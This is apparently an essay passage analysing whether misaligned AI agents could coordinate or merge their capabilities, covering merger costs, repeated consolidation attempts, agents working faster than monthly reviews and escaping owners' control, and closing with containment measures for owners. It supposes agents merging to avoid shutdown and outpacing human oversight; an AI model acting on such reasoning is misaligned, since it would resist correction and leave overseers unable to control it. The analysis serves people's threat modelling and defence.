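An AI agent is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users didn't intend. Dai was writing about AGIs that do what one person wants, but his reasoning about coordination applies to any agents that share a goal, even a bad one. Misaligned copies of one model could cooperate as easily as loyal ones, unless each copy's goal concerned only itself.

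Different models with different misaligned goals would have more trouble. Dai had suggested earlier that AGIs might cooperate by doing something like merging their utility functions, which describe mathematically how much an agent values each outcome. Two agents could then both work for an agreed compromise. But a system may have no explicit utility function to merge, and combining two models' weights isn't a substitute, because the combined model might pursue one agent's goal, some mixture of the two, or something neither wanted. An agent that cared about its own goal would have good reason to avoid that risk.

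Those agents could still accept a common controller or bargain with each other. They would then have to check whether the others were keeping the agreement, which takes time and computing power. Agents from different developers would also have to reconcile their conventions and tools. If they tried to combine their models by further training, they would need access to the weights, suitable data and a lot of computing power, and the owners of the computers might notice.

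The merged group would lose the most capability on work whose parts depend on each other, such as a long plan that changes whenever one agent learns something new. In the experiments with groups of agents, losses on such tasks were large, although stronger models lost less.

Other work needs hardly any coordination. If many agents look separately for a single weakness in a computer system, only one has to find it. If each agent has an independent 1% chance of success, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 succeeds. Copies of one model tend to miss the same things, so the true figure would be lower, but adding agents wouldn't create much confusion.

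Misaligned agents might not need to arrange a merger. If thousands of companies replace their various models with one vendor's because it is cheaper, copies of that model will do much of the work that different systems used to do. The companies will have paid for the integration and fixed its faults. If the model turns out to be misaligned, its copies will already behave similarly and have access to many organisations, though they may still lack a way to communicate.

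A merged group can waste much of its capacity and still be more capable than either original group, so the losses from merging don't necessarily make it safe. If two groups can each do 100 units of work and lose 30% by joining, together they can still do 140. People who could contain a group capable of up to 120 units could contain either one alone, but not the merged group. The merger would be dangerous even though a company would count it as having negative synergies.

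A high failure rate offers little protection when agents can keep trying. If each attempt to consolidate has a 90% chance of failing and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 88%. People would be safer if each failed attempt alerted them to the danger and they responded before the next one.

Agents might also merge even if this reduced their total output. Executives do this when a larger company gives them more pay or security, and a misaligned agent might do it to control more resources or to stop its owner from shutting it down. Bad corporate mergers at least face some correction afterwards. Kaplan cites research showing that acquirers whose shares fell when the merger was announced were more likely to receive hostile takeover bids, and that their chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs. Agents that had escaped their owners' control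 would have no shareholders to replace them.

Even a failed consolidation could hurt people who had no part in it. When TSB's new platform failed, the bank's customers couldn't get to their money. If misaligned agents were running payments or hospital records, a botched attempt to join their systems could cause similar damage, whether or not the agents became more powerful. Agents that never merged could also do harm.

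Delay is useful if people can detect the consolidation and still have the means to stop it. An integration that takes two companies two years would take about 15 days if AI agents did every step 50 times faster, so a company that reviews its agents' messages once a month could miss the whole process. Training runs and steps that require human approval wouldn't speed up as much, so owners may gain more time by controlling those steps than by relying on the agents to misunderstand each other.

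Owners could make unwanted consolidation harder by using models from several developers, giving agents access only to the systems they need, and restricting messages between groups of agents. These measures also make it harder for owners to combine the agents for legitimate work.
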